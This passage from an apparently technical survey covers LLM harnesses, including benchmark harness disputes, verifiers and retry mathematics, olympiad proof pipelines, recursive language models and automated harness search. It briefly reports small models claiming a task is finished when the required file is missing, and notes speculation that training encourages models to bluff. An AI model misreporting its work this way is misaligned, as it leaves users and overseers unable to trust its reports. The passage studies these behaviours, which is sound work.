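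OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% in its summary of results. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compare this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison changes both the model and the harness. But Constantin's headline understates the model's contribution, since Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, about 55 points more than Sol.

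Newer models have narrowed some of the gaps but not closed them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. The two models were nearly level with the Provider Adapter but about 20 points apart with the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%.

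### The builder's knowledge and the model's own work

The ARC-AGI-3 harnesses raise scores in two ways. Some contain their builder's knowledge of the task, while others mainly keep what the model has already worked out, which would otherwise be discarded. The harness that replays human moves is entirely of the first kind, since the model contributes nothing to its 100% score. OpenAI's two settings are of the second kind, since they contain nothing about games and preserve only what comes from the model's own run.

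Most harnesses contain some of both. WorldModeler, a specialized harness that Fox and colleagues used for comparison, has a prompt of about 600 lines that instructs the model to write a Python simulator of each game and keep it up to date. The harness also provides helper scripts and two assistant agents. PRO-LONG has a prompt of about 30 lines and a log. On the public games, GPT-5.5 scored 45.1% in WorldModeler, 41.2% in PRO-LONG and 24.0% in the plain coding agent. The log alone achieved most of the specialized harness's gain, with 5.8 times fewer tokens. In m0r0, the model wrote a simulator without being told to.

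Testing a harness on a different task is a good way to check how much task knowledge it contains. Fox and colleagues tried PRO-LONG on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent, and let the agent play five games in a row with the log carried over. The log improved scores only modestly after the first game. After five, the best score averaged 24.5% with GPT-5.6, compared with 13.5% without the log, and Kimi K3 also roughly doubled its score. A collection of tricks for ARC-AGI-3 would probably not have improved NetHack scores this much.

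The boundary is still unclear. Someone chose to have the log record the score and the board after each action, which suits games but might not suit legal research. A Python tool contains no strategy, but it gives the model something the human testers did not have. In ARC Prize's own trial of PRO-LONG, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then extended it to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

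### Which condition is the fair one

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it gives every company's model the same interface, which makes a difference in scores easier to attribute to the models. The foundation also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, because untrained people solve them without special help. It now also publishes Provider Adapter scores, which separately measure how well a model plays with the context management its provider designed for it.

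OpenAI prefers the second condition because it matches how the company trains its models and how customers use them. Its models are trained to reason privately and to have that reasoning available later. A generic harness that discards the reasoning treats all models the same, but it puts these models in a situation they weren't trained for. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but that doesn't affect whether its argument is sound.

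The comparison with people supports OpenAI's position more than ARC Prize's argument suggests. The human testers had no notepad, but on each move they remembered their thinking from the previous one, so discarding a model's reasoning after every action imposes a handicap that no human player had. However, anyone can read the notes in a Standard run and see what the model relied on, whereas even ARC Prize can't inspect the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. Provider Adapter scores also reflect each company's context management together with its model. This suits a customer choosing between two products, but it makes the scores less useful to a researcher who wants to know which network is better at learning a new game.

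## Verification: checking, selecting and retrying answers

Because each call samples its text at random, the same model may solve a problem on one try and fail on the next, and the wrong answer is often worded as confidently as the right one. A *verifier* is anything that judges a candidate answer, or a single step of one, so that the harness can keep it, discard it or send it back to the model. Verifiers differ mainly in how much information they add to what the model already had.

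### From votes to proof checkers

Majority voting adds the least of these methods, because it only counts answers. The harness asks the same question several times and returns the most common answer, which researchers call self-consistency. This helps when the wrong answers vary enough that the right one is still the most common. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on the school word problems of the GSM8K benchmark. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, a vote among three 82.5%, and a vote among nine 88.2%. Voting requires short answers that a program can compare. Two correct proofs of the same theorem almost never match word for word, so proofs need a different check.

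A model can also judge its own answer in a separate call. The weights are the same, so this verifier knows no more than the solver did, but looking for a fault in a finished argument is a different task from inventing the argument. A second model, or the same model after further training, adds whatever its own training gave it, and its mistakes may fall in different places. (The draft-verify harness is a mixed case, since the same model does the checking but reads newly retrieved cases first.)

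Tests and proof checkers add information from outside any model. A test runs the model's program and compares its output with what the task requires. A proof checker such as Lean uses a small program, the kernel, to check every inference in a proof written in a formal language. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Google's Gemini DeepThink produced a proof and Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. The kernel could guarantee that the proof established the formal statement, which neither model could do, but a person still has to check that this statement is the intended one.

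A claim described as "verified" may have been reviewed only by a language model. *Turing Agent* (2026) points out that two recent systems for research mathematics, Danus and Ansatz, accept intermediate claims after such a review, with no formal check.

Outside checks can be simple. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) built a harness for models small enough to run on a laptop. Such models often report a task as finished when the required file doesn't exist, so the harness inspects the working folder and doesn't accept the task as finished if the file is missing. Switching off five of the harness's six completion checks lowered the score by 0.152 points on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instruction in the prompt did not make up the difference.

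### Selecting, retrying and revising

In *best-of-n*, the harness makes $n$ calls, the verifier scores every answer, and the harness returns the highest-scoring one. The calls can run at the same time. The method always returns an answer, even if all $n$ are bad.

In *retry until accepted*, the harness calls the model for one answer at a time, runs a pass/fail verifier on each, and returns the first answer that passes. If the budget runs out first, the harness can report that it found no solution, which best-of-n never does.

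*Critique-and-revise* needs a verifier that describes the problems in a draft. The harness puts the draft and the critique into the next context, the model writes a new draft, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds no serious problems or the budget runs out. Each draft builds on the previous one, which preserves the good parts but can also preserve a bad idea.

### What more tries can and cannot do

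Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one is right, which researchers call *coverage*, is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each sample has probability $p = 0.3$ of being correct, the probability that at least one of $n = 8$ independent samples is correct is $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%. The average of this probability over a set of problems is pass@8. Coverage is the score best-of-n would get with a verifier that made no errors.

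Now let the verifier accept a right answer with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, and let the harness retry until it gets an acceptance. On each try, the harness returns a right answer with probability $pt$ and a wrong one with probability $(1-p)f$. Otherwise it rejects the answer and is back where it started. Rejected tries therefore drop out of the calculation, and the share of returned answers that are right is

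$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

With $p = 0.3$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, this comes to $0.27/(0.27+0.14)$, or 66%. Allowing more tries doesn't raise this percentage. The harness accepts an answer within eight tries more than 98% of the time, but about a third of the answers it accepts are wrong. Reducing $f$ to 0.02 raises the accuracy of accepted answers to 95%.

Dividing the chance of a right answer by the chance of a wrong one makes the reason clearer:

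$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

The verifier multiplies the model's odds of a right answer by $t/f$, where $t$ is the share of right answers it accepts and $f$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the two shares are equal, the verifier adds calls without improving accuracy. A strict verifier that rejects many right answers can still be useful, because the model can try again. Halving $t$ from 0.9 to 0.45 while $f$ stays at 0.02 lowers the accuracy only from 95% to 91%, though the model needs more tries.

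The same verifier does much worse on a hard problem. With $p = 0.01$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.02$, only 31% of accepted answers are right, because 99% of the answers it checks are wrong and it accepts 2% of those. A proof checker brings $f$ close to zero, so accepted answers are almost always right however small $p$ is. But when $p$ is small, it takes many tries to get an accepted answer, about $1/(pt)$ on average.

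### Checking each step

Long answers offer many places to go wrong. If an answer has 20 steps and each is right with probability 0.95, all 20 are right with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Suppose that a verifier catches every wrong step immediately and the model retries it once. A step now fails only if both tries fail, which happens with probability $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, and the whole answer succeeds with probability

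$$(1-0.0025)^{20} \approx 0.95.$$

With an equally good verifier that checked only the finished answer and allowed one complete retry, the success rate would be 59%. Checking each step does better because the model keeps the steps it got right. But the 95% depends heavily on the verifier, and falls to 79% if it misses one wrong step in five.

A run can also consist of valid steps that don't lead to a solution. The harness then has to delete several steps and try another route. Gai and colleagues do this with a backtracking verifier on bracket strings and Sokoban puzzles.

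### Mistakes that repeat

Over a whole benchmark, tries are not independent, because some problems are much harder for a model than others. A model that always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven has an average success rate of 0.3, but eight tries per problem give a coverage of 30%, not the 94% that independent tries would give. Real models fall between these two cases. Verifier errors also repeat. If a verifier with $f = 0.2$ erred independently each time, a wrong answer would pass five checks only 0.03% of the time. If instead one wrong answer in five has a flaw that the verifier can't detect, those answers pass every time.

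Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, measured both effects in a system that NVIDIA entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The system uses three versions of the model Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one with extra reinforcement learning (training by reward) on proofs, and one fine-tuned on example proofs. It writes 384 proofs for each problem. The two specially trained versions then each judge every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if it gets full marks all 16 times. Otherwise it revises the best proofs using the critiques, for up to eight rounds. It scored 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required.

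On 30 practice problems worth 210 points, doubling the reinforcement-learning version's first-round tries from 128 to 256 per problem raised the score of the top-ranked proofs from 135 to 139. Adding 64 tries by the fine-tuned version instead used about as many tokens and raised the score to 159, because the fine-tuned version solved problems that the other version couldn't.

Moshkov and colleagues tested the verifiers by comparing their verdicts on 300 proofs with those of a jury of three models from other companies. The table gives the acceptance rates for several rules, and its last column gives the results of using those rates in the retry formula with $p = 0.3$.

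| Who judges, and the rule | Right proofs accepted ($t$) | Wrong proofs accepted ($f$) | Accuracy if $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release, all 8 judgments | 77.2% | 31.6% | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning, all 8 | 35.8% | 12.4% | 55% |
| Fine-tuned, all 8 | 30.9% | 4.5% | 75% |
| Both trained versions, all 16 | 18.7% | 1.1% | 88% |
| Both trained versions, at least 14 of 16 | 40.6% | 17.0% | 51% |

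The accuracies are only illustrative because the sample contained an unusual number of difficult, high-scoring proofs, but the comparison between rules is still useful. The submitted rule rejected four out of five correct proofs. The designers accepted this because a rejected proof can still be revised, or submitted if nothing better appears, whereas accepting a wrong proof ends the search. Using two different judges also helped more than extra judgments alone would suggest. The fine-tuned version accepted eight wrong proofs. The reinforcement-learning version rejected six of them, while the general release would have rejected only two.

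The three versions gave the last two wrong proofs full marks in all 24 judgments. One proof had a small formal slip, but the other claimed an optimum that a simple counterexample refuted. At the contest, the system's verifier and the outside jury also gave too much credit on Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders awarded one point each. Both put the system's score at about 32. The jury consisted of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, so even models from different companies can overlook the same faults. The jury is therefore an imperfect standard for the table.

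### Self-correction without outside feedback

Early experiments gave little evidence that a model could check its own answers. Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again, with no hint about whether the first answer was right. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K, and Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

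Earlier papers had reported gains from the same revision procedure because their programs consulted the answer key and stopped revising once the answer was right. With that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7%. Even a model that revises poorly benefits from the rule, because it can't replace a right answer with a wrong one, and each answer marked wrong leaves fewer options to choose from.

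Reviewing answers without the answer key can lower the accuracy of a model that is usually right, because it has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair. Suppose a model gets 95 answers in 100 right, and its review repairs two of the five wrong answers but spoils one right answer in twenty. It gains two right answers and loses nearly five. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was more likely to spoil a right answer on GSM8K than to repair a wrong one. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) also found that models had difficulty locating errors, though they could correct them once shown where they were.

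Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains depended on weak baselines. On a constrained writing task, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 when the first prompt was vague. With a better first prompt, the score was 81.8 without self-correction and 75.1 with it. Debate, in which several copies of a model criticize one another's answers, scored 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, five points below a simple vote among the same number of responses.

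### The IMO 2025 pipeline

Two years later, self-checking worked much better on a harder task. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop in which one model both writes and checks proofs, without tools or web access:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt demands rigour and asks for partial results if the model has no complete proof.
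2. A new call reviews and improves the draft.
3. The model, now with a grader's instructions, checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report. The report distinguishes critical errors, which break the argument, from steps that may be true but lack justification.
4. An optional call removes mistaken complaints from the report.
5. The model revises the solution, and the program returns to step 3.
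6. The program accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and gives up on one that keeps showing serious faults.

The loop solved five of the six problems of the 2025 olympiad whether it ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 or GPT-5. It failed on Problem 6 with all three models. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, had scored every model below 40% on the same contest, with 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok-4 and 38.1% for GPT-5.

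These baselines already included a verifier, because each model wrote 32 solutions and selected one for human graders to mark. In other respects the comparison favors the loop. Huang and Yang ran it repeatedly until it produced a solution, and they counted whole problems, while MathArena's graders counted points. They also give five out of six as 85.7% instead of 83.3%. MathArena ran a cleaner test, using the published code on a 2025 contest for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% in the loop, enough to move it from 92nd to 3rd place among 434 human contestants.

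Some of that gain may have come from extra reasoning tokens rather than from checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens in one call, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Each further call let it use up to 32,768 more. Huang and Yang didn't measure how often their verifier erred, though they report that it seldom missed a critical error. Compared with the 2023 experiments, their loop had much stronger models, a separate prompt for grading, and revisions that responded to specific objections, but no experiment shows which of these mattered most.

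Olympiad problems no longer require the loop. In July 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the six new IMO problems without any harness or tools and with a limit of 256,000 output tokens. The model wrote four solutions to each. A panel of three models judged all 24 correct, and human experts gave full marks to the six that they graded, for a score of 42 out of 42, which no loop could improve. (One solution ran out of tokens, so Anthropic sampled it again at lower effort.) The longer limit leaves room to draft, check and correct inside a single call, although we can't tell from the score how much of this Opus 5 did. NVIDIA's system generated 2.3 billion tokens on the same problems and scored 30, so even a large amount of checking did not make up for a weaker model.

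### Aletheia and research mathematics

Verifiers have more to do on research problems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system in which a generator, a verifier and a reviser all call a Gemini model. According to *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), the verifier passes a correct solution to the output and sends one with minor faults to the reviser. If it finds a critical flaw, it sends the problem back to the generator for a fresh start. Aletheia returns no solution if it reaches a preset limit on attempts.

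The design separates the finished solution from the reasoning that produced it. Feng and colleagues observed that a model then detects flaws it missed while writing. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of thought may lend misleading support to a wrong conclusion, but they don't settle which explanation is right.

Aletheia scored 93% on 30 olympiad-level problems, and 96% on the 29 for which it returned a solution. It returned solutions to fewer than 60% of an internal set of doctoral-level exercises, and over 82% of those solutions were right. Gemini Deep Think with the same base model scored lower on both sets at every amount of computation that Feng and colleagues tried. Deep Think already explores several ideas in parallel, so this comparison measures the gain over another harness rather than over a single model call.

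A trial on open problems was much less flattering to the verifier. In December 2025 Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that human mathematicians could clearly mark as right or wrong, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid but answered a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one, and only 13 answered the real question. The retry formula makes such a result unsurprising. When a model can solve very few of the problems, even a fairly careful verifier passes mostly wrong answers. A proof checker would have caught the 137 but could have accepted the 50, if their formal statements contained the same misreading. (The Gemini model in this trial was also substantially weaker than the one behind the benchmark scores.)

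Deep Think later solved 8 of the 13 with about twice the computation. The comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems that Aletheia had solved.

In February 2026 Aletheia attempted FirstProof, ten lemmas from mathematicians' recent research whose proofs were not yet public. Two runs with different base models returned solutions to the same six problems and nothing for the other four. Most experts judged four solutions correct in one run and five in the other. The reported result of six out of six counts the better solution to each problem, so human experts did the last round of selection.

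### Right answers with nobody to pick them

Without its verifier, the model with $p = 0.3$ still produces at least one right answer in eight tries 94% of the time, but a user who picks one of the eight at random gets a right answer only 30% of the time. A removal test would therefore show a steep fall in the score even though the model writes the same answers as before. Voting can recover part of the loss when the answers are short, provided that no wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 30% of the tries give the right number and 40% agree on the same wrong number, adding more tries makes the wrong number more likely to win the vote.

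When the harness is removed, what the model can still do depends on what did the checking. In Huang and Yang's loop, the model checked its own work, so it keeps the ability to find faults, and a user can still ask it for a review by hand. It loses the program that required five clean checks and passed each bug report to the next draft. NVIDIA's system would lose more if it had to rely on one version of Nemotron, because each version let through errors that another caught. A model without access to Lean or a test suite loses information that was never in its weights, namely whether a particular proof holds or a particular program runs. It may learn to predict the result well, but its predictions can be wrong. On a problem with $p = 0.01$, replacing a perfect checker with one that passes 2% of wrong answers lowers the accuracy of accepted answers from 100% to 31%.

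## Control flow: dividing the task and moving work into code

A verifier's result has no effect until the harness acts on it. After a failed check, the harness could ask for a revision, start again, split the problem into smaller ones or give up. The rules that select the next step are the harness's *control flow*. They also determine how much of the task the model does, because ordinary code can do some steps.

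### Who picks the next step

In Zhao and colleagues' formula, deterministic code (the transition $\tau$) turns each reply into the next state. Harnesses differ in how much a reply determines which step comes next. In a *fixed pipeline* such as draft-verify, the programmer sets the order of the calls in advance, and the code only inserts each reply into the next prompt. Pipelines are predictable and easy to test, but they take the same steps on every problem, even when a problem needs fewer or different steps.

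In a loop like ReAct's, the reply names the next action and the code carries it out:

```
history = task
repeat at most 50 times:
    reply = call(model, history)
    if reply contains a final answer:
        return that answer
    result = run(the action named in reply)
    history = history + reply + result
return "no answer"
```

Here the model can respond to a surprising search result or an error message. It can also choose useless actions, and every action makes the history longer. Only the limit of 50 guarantees that the program ends.

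The loop follows a single path. A *tree search* keeps several partial solutions, has the model generate continuations of each, and uses a verifier to decide which to extend. Without pruning, three continuations at each of ten steps give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ complete paths. If the harness keeps only the five highest-rated partial solutions at each step, it examines at most $5 \times 3 \times 10 = 150$ continuations, but an early misjudgment by the verifier can discard a path that would have worked.

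*Parallel workers* suit tasks with independent parts, such as reviewing forty files. Each worker is a separate series of calls with its own context, so the job takes as long as the slowest worker. One worker's findings don't appear in another's context unless the harness adds them.

### Recursive language models

In all these designs, a programmer decided how to divide the work. A recursive language model leaves the division to the model. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) puts the whole input into a Python session as a variable called `context`. The model writes code to examine the variable, sees only shortened outputs, and can use a function that sends a question and a piece of text to another call. In simplified form:

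```
function RLM(question, context):
    log = question + "the variable 'context' holds the input"
    repeat at most 20 times:
        code = call(model, log)
        output = run(code)        # code may itself call RLM on a part
        if code has set 'answer':
            return answer
        log = log + code + the first lines of output
    return "no answer"
```

Suppose the input is 2,000 e-mails and the question is how many of them are complaints. The model might write:

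```
parts = split(context, 50 e-mails each)
counts = [RLM("How many of these are complaints?", p) for p in parts]
answer = sum(counts)
```

Forty sub-calls then read 50 e-mails each, and Python adds up their counts. No call reads all 2,000 e-mails, and the main call's log stays short because the counts go into a variable. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the run as a stack of frames, where the model reads only the top frame. When a sub-call finishes, its frame is removed and only its answer goes back to the call below.

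Before the idea had its name, *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) let one Python session start others for sub-tasks, and reported that this recursion was crucial for solving them in its experiments.

### A plan before the solution

The plan-solve harness is at the opposite extreme, since it has two calls in a fixed order. Zhao and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0.3 for the plan, to keep it stable, and to 0.6 for the solution. These are the scores of the untrained Qwen3-8B with one attempt per problem:

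| Benchmark | Without the harness | With plan-solve |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.33% | 40.00% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.67% | 40.00% |
| OlympiadBench (a tenth of the problems) | 55.88% | 64.71% |
| HMMT 2025 | 6.67% | 29.17% |
| Average | 25.64% | 43.47% |

The two AIME sets have 30 problems each, so the rise on AIME 2025 is from five solved problems to twelve.

One of the OlympiadBench problems shows what a plan can contribute. It asks for the coefficient of $x^{10}$ in $f(f(x))$, where $f(x) = x + x^2 + x^4 + x^8 + \cdots$. The plan reduces this to counting the ways to write 10 as an ordered sum of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 powers of two, and notes that $2+8$ and $8+2$ count separately. The solver then only has to add $0 + 2 + 10 + 28 = 40$. A solver that counts $2+8$ once gets 39, with no mistake in its arithmetic. (This plan comes from a training run, in which the planner could read the reference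 solution. For the scores in the table it had only the problem.)

The harness also allowed more output, with 4,096 tokens for the plan and 8,192 for the solution, or 12,288 in total. The general limit for a reply in these experiments was 8,192. The extra tokens matter for competition problems because a derivation that reaches the limit before stating its answer scores zero. Zhao and colleagues report no results for a single call with 12,288 tokens, or for one that had to begin with a plan. The 17.8 points are therefore the joint effect of the extra tokens, the instruction to plan, and the fresh context in which the solver reads the finished plan.

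### A strong model programs for a weak one

A model can also write a harness. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini. The task was theory of mind, which means working out what other people see, believe and want. In a simple question, a person might leave the room before someone else moves an object, and the model has to work out where the first person will look for it.

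The four benchmarks contain 3,900 such questions. Each builder received 195 of them (5%) with the correct answers, wrote a harness, tested it on those questions and revised it based on the mistakes. Builders used about five test runs on average. A person then ran the finished harness on the full set. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 across the four benchmarks. In the best harness, which GPT-5.5 wrote in Codex, it averaged 0.912.

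That is the best of 57 attempts. The mean was 0.763, and all 57 beat the plain prompt. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 without a harness. Many of these programs therefore raised the score more than switching to that model would.

Qian and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to code that takes over unreliable reasoning, separate handling of each benchmark, and strict answer formats. The last two are hard to test with their data because every harness enforced an answer format and 54 of the 57 handled the benchmarks separately, so there are almost no harnesses without these features to compare against. The plain-prompt scores are weak evidence that the format mattered. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.503 on BigToM and 0.412 on MMToM-QA. Questions in both have two options, so guessing would score about 0.5. The MMToM-QA score is below that, so the model was probably misreading some questions consistently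 or giving answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

For the role of code there is a direct measurement. In 18 runs, the harness labelled each answer by its origin, so Qian and colleagues could count the questions that code or fixed rules answered without the model. Some of those runs:

| Builder of the harness | Answered by code or rules | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in Claude Code | 100% | 0.879 |
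| GPT-5.5, in Codex | 99% | 0.903 |
| GPT-5.5, in Codex (best run) | 86% | 0.912 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in Cursor | 62% | 0.865 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Claude Code | 46% | 0.870 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 at medium effort, in Cursor | 10% | 0.664 |

In the top row, GPT-5.4-mini produced none of the answers, so removing the model instead of the harness would leave the score at 0.879. The 39-point gain is real, but it comes from a Python program that Opus wrote after studying 195 examples.

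Across the 18 runs, harnesses that left less to the model scored higher (a correlation of 0.72). Differences between the builders probably explain part of this, since the strongest builders wrote the most rules and may also have written better prompts. Sonnet's harness left more than half the questions to GPT-5.4-mini and scored almost as well as the one that left none.

How much the model still does depends on the benchmark. Code answered about 94% of BigToM's questions, because it can often determine from the wording whether a character saw the change. It answered only 36% of the questions in MuMA-ToM, where the evidence is in free dialogue. The harness narrows those questions and fixes the form of the answer, but the model still has to interpret the conversation. Hi-ToM, with questions about what one character thinks another thinks, is in between. The eight best harnesses scored 0.999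 on questions without this nesting and 0.700 on questions with four levels of it.

GPT-5.4-mini could also write a useful harness for itself. The programs it wrote in Cursor raised its score to 0.706, compared with an average of 0.754 for the other builders in Cursor. So the model could work out much of the tests' structure when it had labelled examples and time to write code, even though it failed to apply that structure when it answered the questions one by one.

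### Searching for a harness

Builders in this experiment kept their own notes on a handful of revisions. Meta-Harness, the system with which Lee and colleagues found draft-verify, runs a longer search and keeps everything. It holds the model $M$ fixed and looks for the harness $H$ with the highest score $S(M, H)$. Each candidate is a single Python file that can change the prompts, the retrieval, the memory and the order of calls. The search goes like this:

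1. A program runs a few existing harnesses on a set of practice tasks, the search set. It saves each one's code, scores and full traces in a folder.
2. Claude Code, with Opus 4.6, reads whichever files it chooses, forms a view of why earlier harnesses failed, and writes new ones.
3. The program checks that the new files run, scores them on the search set and saves their folders next to the others.
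4. After a fixed number of rounds, the program takes the harnesses that offer the best trade-offs between accuracy and context length, and tests them on new tasks.

A typical search tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. A single evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far more than fits in a context window, so Claude Code searches them with ordinary command-line tools. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round.

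The traces mattered most. Lee and colleagues repeated the search for text classification while limiting what Claude Code could read about earlier candidates. With code and scores alone, the best candidate reached 41.3% on the search set. Adding summaries written by a model gave 38.7%, and access to the raw traces gave 56.7%. Even the median candidate found with traces, at 50.0%, beat the best one found without them. Traces may help because they can show how a harness failed, for example by retrieving five examples of the same wrong label, which suggests a repair that a score alone would not.

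The chosen classification harness averaged 48.6% on the test questions of three datasets, compared with 40.9% for the best harness written by people. Nearly all of that lead came from predicting diseases and criminal charges. On the chemistry task it scored 14%, no better than some simple prompts with examples. On nine datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the same human-written harness and 67.0% for the model without examples. Some of its lead therefore carried over to other classification tasks, but most was specific to the datasets it was tuned on.

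The result on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long tasks in a computer terminal, is weaker evidence. With Opus 4.6, the search produced a harness that solved 76.4%, while Terminus-KIRA, one of the harnesses it started from, solved 74.7%. The difference is about one and a half tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for both the search and the test. They checked the code for answers to particular tasks, but that check can't detect a general rule that happens to suit these tasks. ForgeCode, another team's harness, reportedly scored 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score. The comparison with a hand-written harness also doesn't show whether plain resampling with the same budget would have done as well.

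Lee and colleagues believe that this kind of search became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which measures how well models improve a given harness, finds that newer releases generally do better. But a search can also fail to find a better harness. *HERO* (2026) re-ran Meta-Harness on database and programming tasks with GPT-5 as the proposer, and included a rule to keep the original harness if no candidate beat it.

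### Making an unfamiliar task look familiar

Moving work into code explains gains on tasks with a structure that rules can capture. Alex Zhang, a researcher at MIT, has a more general explanation of why dividing a task helps. In April, *The Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis* (Zhang, Li and Khattab, 2026) argued that leading models can do far more than users get from them, because people use individual calls poorly. In July, *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* (Zhang and Khattab, 2026) added a mechanism, arguing that a good harness makes every call "locally in-distribution". This means that each call resembles the text the model was trained on, even if the whole task does not.

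The e-mail example shows how this could work. Each sub-call is familiar because the model has seen many requests to judge fifty e-mails, even if it has never seen 2,000 at once. The main call is familiar too, because the model reads only a question and some information about a variable, then writes code to split the e-mails, ask about each batch and add up the answers. If the variable held 20,000 product reviews instead, the main call would look nearly the same. Main calls for tasks with the same structure are thus almost identical, so a strategy the model has learned for one task should work for the others.

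The mechanism concerns what a model learns when it trains inside such a harness. *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) lists claims that follow from it, including that training on short inputs carries over to inputs 8 to 32 times longer. It also describes a reproduction by Ben Burtenshaw, who trained the small model Qwen3-4B in a recursive harness on 32,000-token inputs from TREC, a dataset for sorting questions by type. The skill carried over to 256,000-token TREC inputs and to spam sorting on 128,000 tokens of messages.

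In another demonstration, from *RLM Code*, the programmer shashikant86 ran one fixed program on 4 records from a shop and on 32 from a support desk. The main call's steps had the same structure in both runs. This confirms that a harness can hide a task's length and subject, but no model chose the steps, so it doesn't test whether a model would use the resemblance well. Whether a prompt is familiar also depends on the training data, which the harness can't change.

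One objection is that two tasks may look alike but need different strategies. Hurley tested this with a pair of tasks. The first is to count the e-mails with a certain property, which can be done by adding the counts from each part. The second is to count the different people who sent e-mails. If Alice and Bob sent e-mails in the first part, and Alice, Bob and Carol did in the second, adding gives five when the answer is three. If training in the harness teaches a habit of splitting and adding, the trained model should do worse at counting senders and about the same at counting e-mails.

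Hurley compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with a version that had extra training in the recursive harness, using 13 matched pairs of tasks. Hurley subtracted the trained version's change on e-mails from its change on senders, so a negative result would support the objection. The result was −0.08 with one random seed and −0.46 with another. Most of the second figure came from the trained version getting better at counting e-mails. The two versions made the double-counting mistake equally often, in two of 13 cases with one seed and one of 13 with the other.

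The test therefore found no sign of the harmful transfer, but it was too small to rule it out. The objection applies only if the two tasks look the same to the model, which Hurley never measured. Zhang's positive claim has better support because Burtenshaw obtained the transfer with a different model, although the two datasets had obviously similar structures.

### Wrong divisions, endless loops and inherited errors

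A wrong division is hard to notice from inside the run because every call can do its own part correctly. In the example with Alice and Bob, both sub-calls count their senders correctly and Python adds the counts correctly, but the plan was to add numbers when the main call needed lists of names. Such mistakes also occur when the task isn't divided. When Hurley gave the untrained model all the e-mails in one call, it was wrong in seven of ten cases, and every time it counted too many people.

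A model may also avoid dividing the task. According to shashikant86, a recursive model can learn to pass the entire input to one sub-call. This works on short practice tasks, where the input fits in one call, but fails on the long tasks the harness is meant to handle.

Loops fail to end when an action leaves the context almost unchanged. If a command returns the same error as before, the model reads nearly the same text and is likely to try the same command again. A harness can stop this with a step limit or a check for repeated actions, but it still has to return something. ReAct's majority vote was one solution. Time limits also affect the results. After one run took 12 minutes, Hurley limited scored runs to ten minutes and counted any that reached the limit as wrong, which could put the slower version at a disadvantage.

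Recursion makes runaway costs more likely. If every call starts ten others, the fourth level down has 10,000 calls. *Recursive Language Models* adds a line to the prompt for one model, Qwen3-Coder, telling it to group related questions instead of making a thousand separate calls.

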